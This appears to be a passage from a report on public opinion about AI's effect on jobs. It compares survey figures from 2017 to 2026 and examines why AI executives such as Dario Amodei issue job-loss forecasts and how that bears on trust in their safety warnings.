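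| Survey | Worried about jobs | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, United States, 2025 | 71% | 77% worried about political chaos; 67% expected consequences beyond our control |
| Seismic Foundation, five countries, June 2025 | 57% | 60% worried about harm to relationships |
| Anthropic, United States | 64% | 56% worried about losing the ability to think for themselves; 52% about misinformation |

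When pollsters ask about control in everyday words, they find nearly as much worry as they do about jobs. They find much less worry about extinction, because most people think it unlikely. Travis M.'s *What's scaring people about AI?* reports that misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest in the 16-item study, well ahead of the other items, which were closely bunched.

Worry about jobs is not much higher than it was during the earlier forecasts. In 2017, 72 per cent of Americans told Pew they were worried about machines doing many human jobs. The Reuters/Ipsos figure eight years later was almost the same, although the questions differ. Gallup (2026) found that 79 per cent of Americans think AI will reduce the number of jobs in the country, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that seven in ten thought AI would cut jobs.

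This pessimism has not yet become a major political division. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and found limited knowledge of AI, widespread pessimism about work and substantial demand for government action. They began by observing that AI had not strongly polarised voters. Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (May 2026) reported that AI was not among Americans' 20 most important issues, though it had been the fastest-rising issue in January. High concern in a survey is therefore a poor measure of how much political attention an issue gets.

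### Warnings from the companies that build AI

Since 2025 some of the most prominent job-loss warnings have come from people who sell or buy AI. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to 10 to 20 per cent. The next month Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said at the Aspen Ideas Festival that AI would replace half of all white-collar workers in the United States. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed with Amodei at a Paris technology fair.

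The forecasters of the 2010s mostly sold advice or research about machines that others made. They relied on surveys of employers and experts' opinions of which tasks a machine could do, and sometimes published no basis for their forecasts. AI companies can see what customers actually ask their models to do, and Anthropic based its estimate for programming tasks on such records. But these records do not show how many people an employer will dismiss or stop hiring, so the old gap between tasks and jobs remains. Amodei did not publish a calculation for his figure of one half.

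Amodei's forecast is easier to check than Gartner's prediction that one job in three would be "converted", because governments measure unemployment every month and his five-year period, which began in May 2025, ends in May 2030. So far unemployment has not risen nearly as much as he forecast, though employers have hired fewer young people in occupations exposed to AI. If AI is the cause, he was right that it would affect people starting out first, but the effect is still far smaller than he suggested.

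Telling investors and corporate customers that a model can do the work of half of all junior office staff also advertises the model, but the warning can alarm voters and invite regulation. By August 2026, TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* reported that technology leaders were trying to calm fears about jobs. Companies benefit from reassurance as well as alarm, so a listener can't judge a speaker's sincerity from either message. The consultancies of the 2010s also benefited from both.

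The same people now warn about both lost jobs and extinction. Amodei, who has forecast job losses, also signed the 2023 statement on extinction, whereas the consultancies' forecasts had been about employment and markets. Distrust of one warning can therefore spread more easily to the other, and someone who hears Amodei's job forecast as a sales pitch will probably discount his safety warnings too, although the evidence for the two is separate. In Anthropic's own survey, only 15 per cent of Americans trusted AI companies to make the right decisions about building and using the technology.
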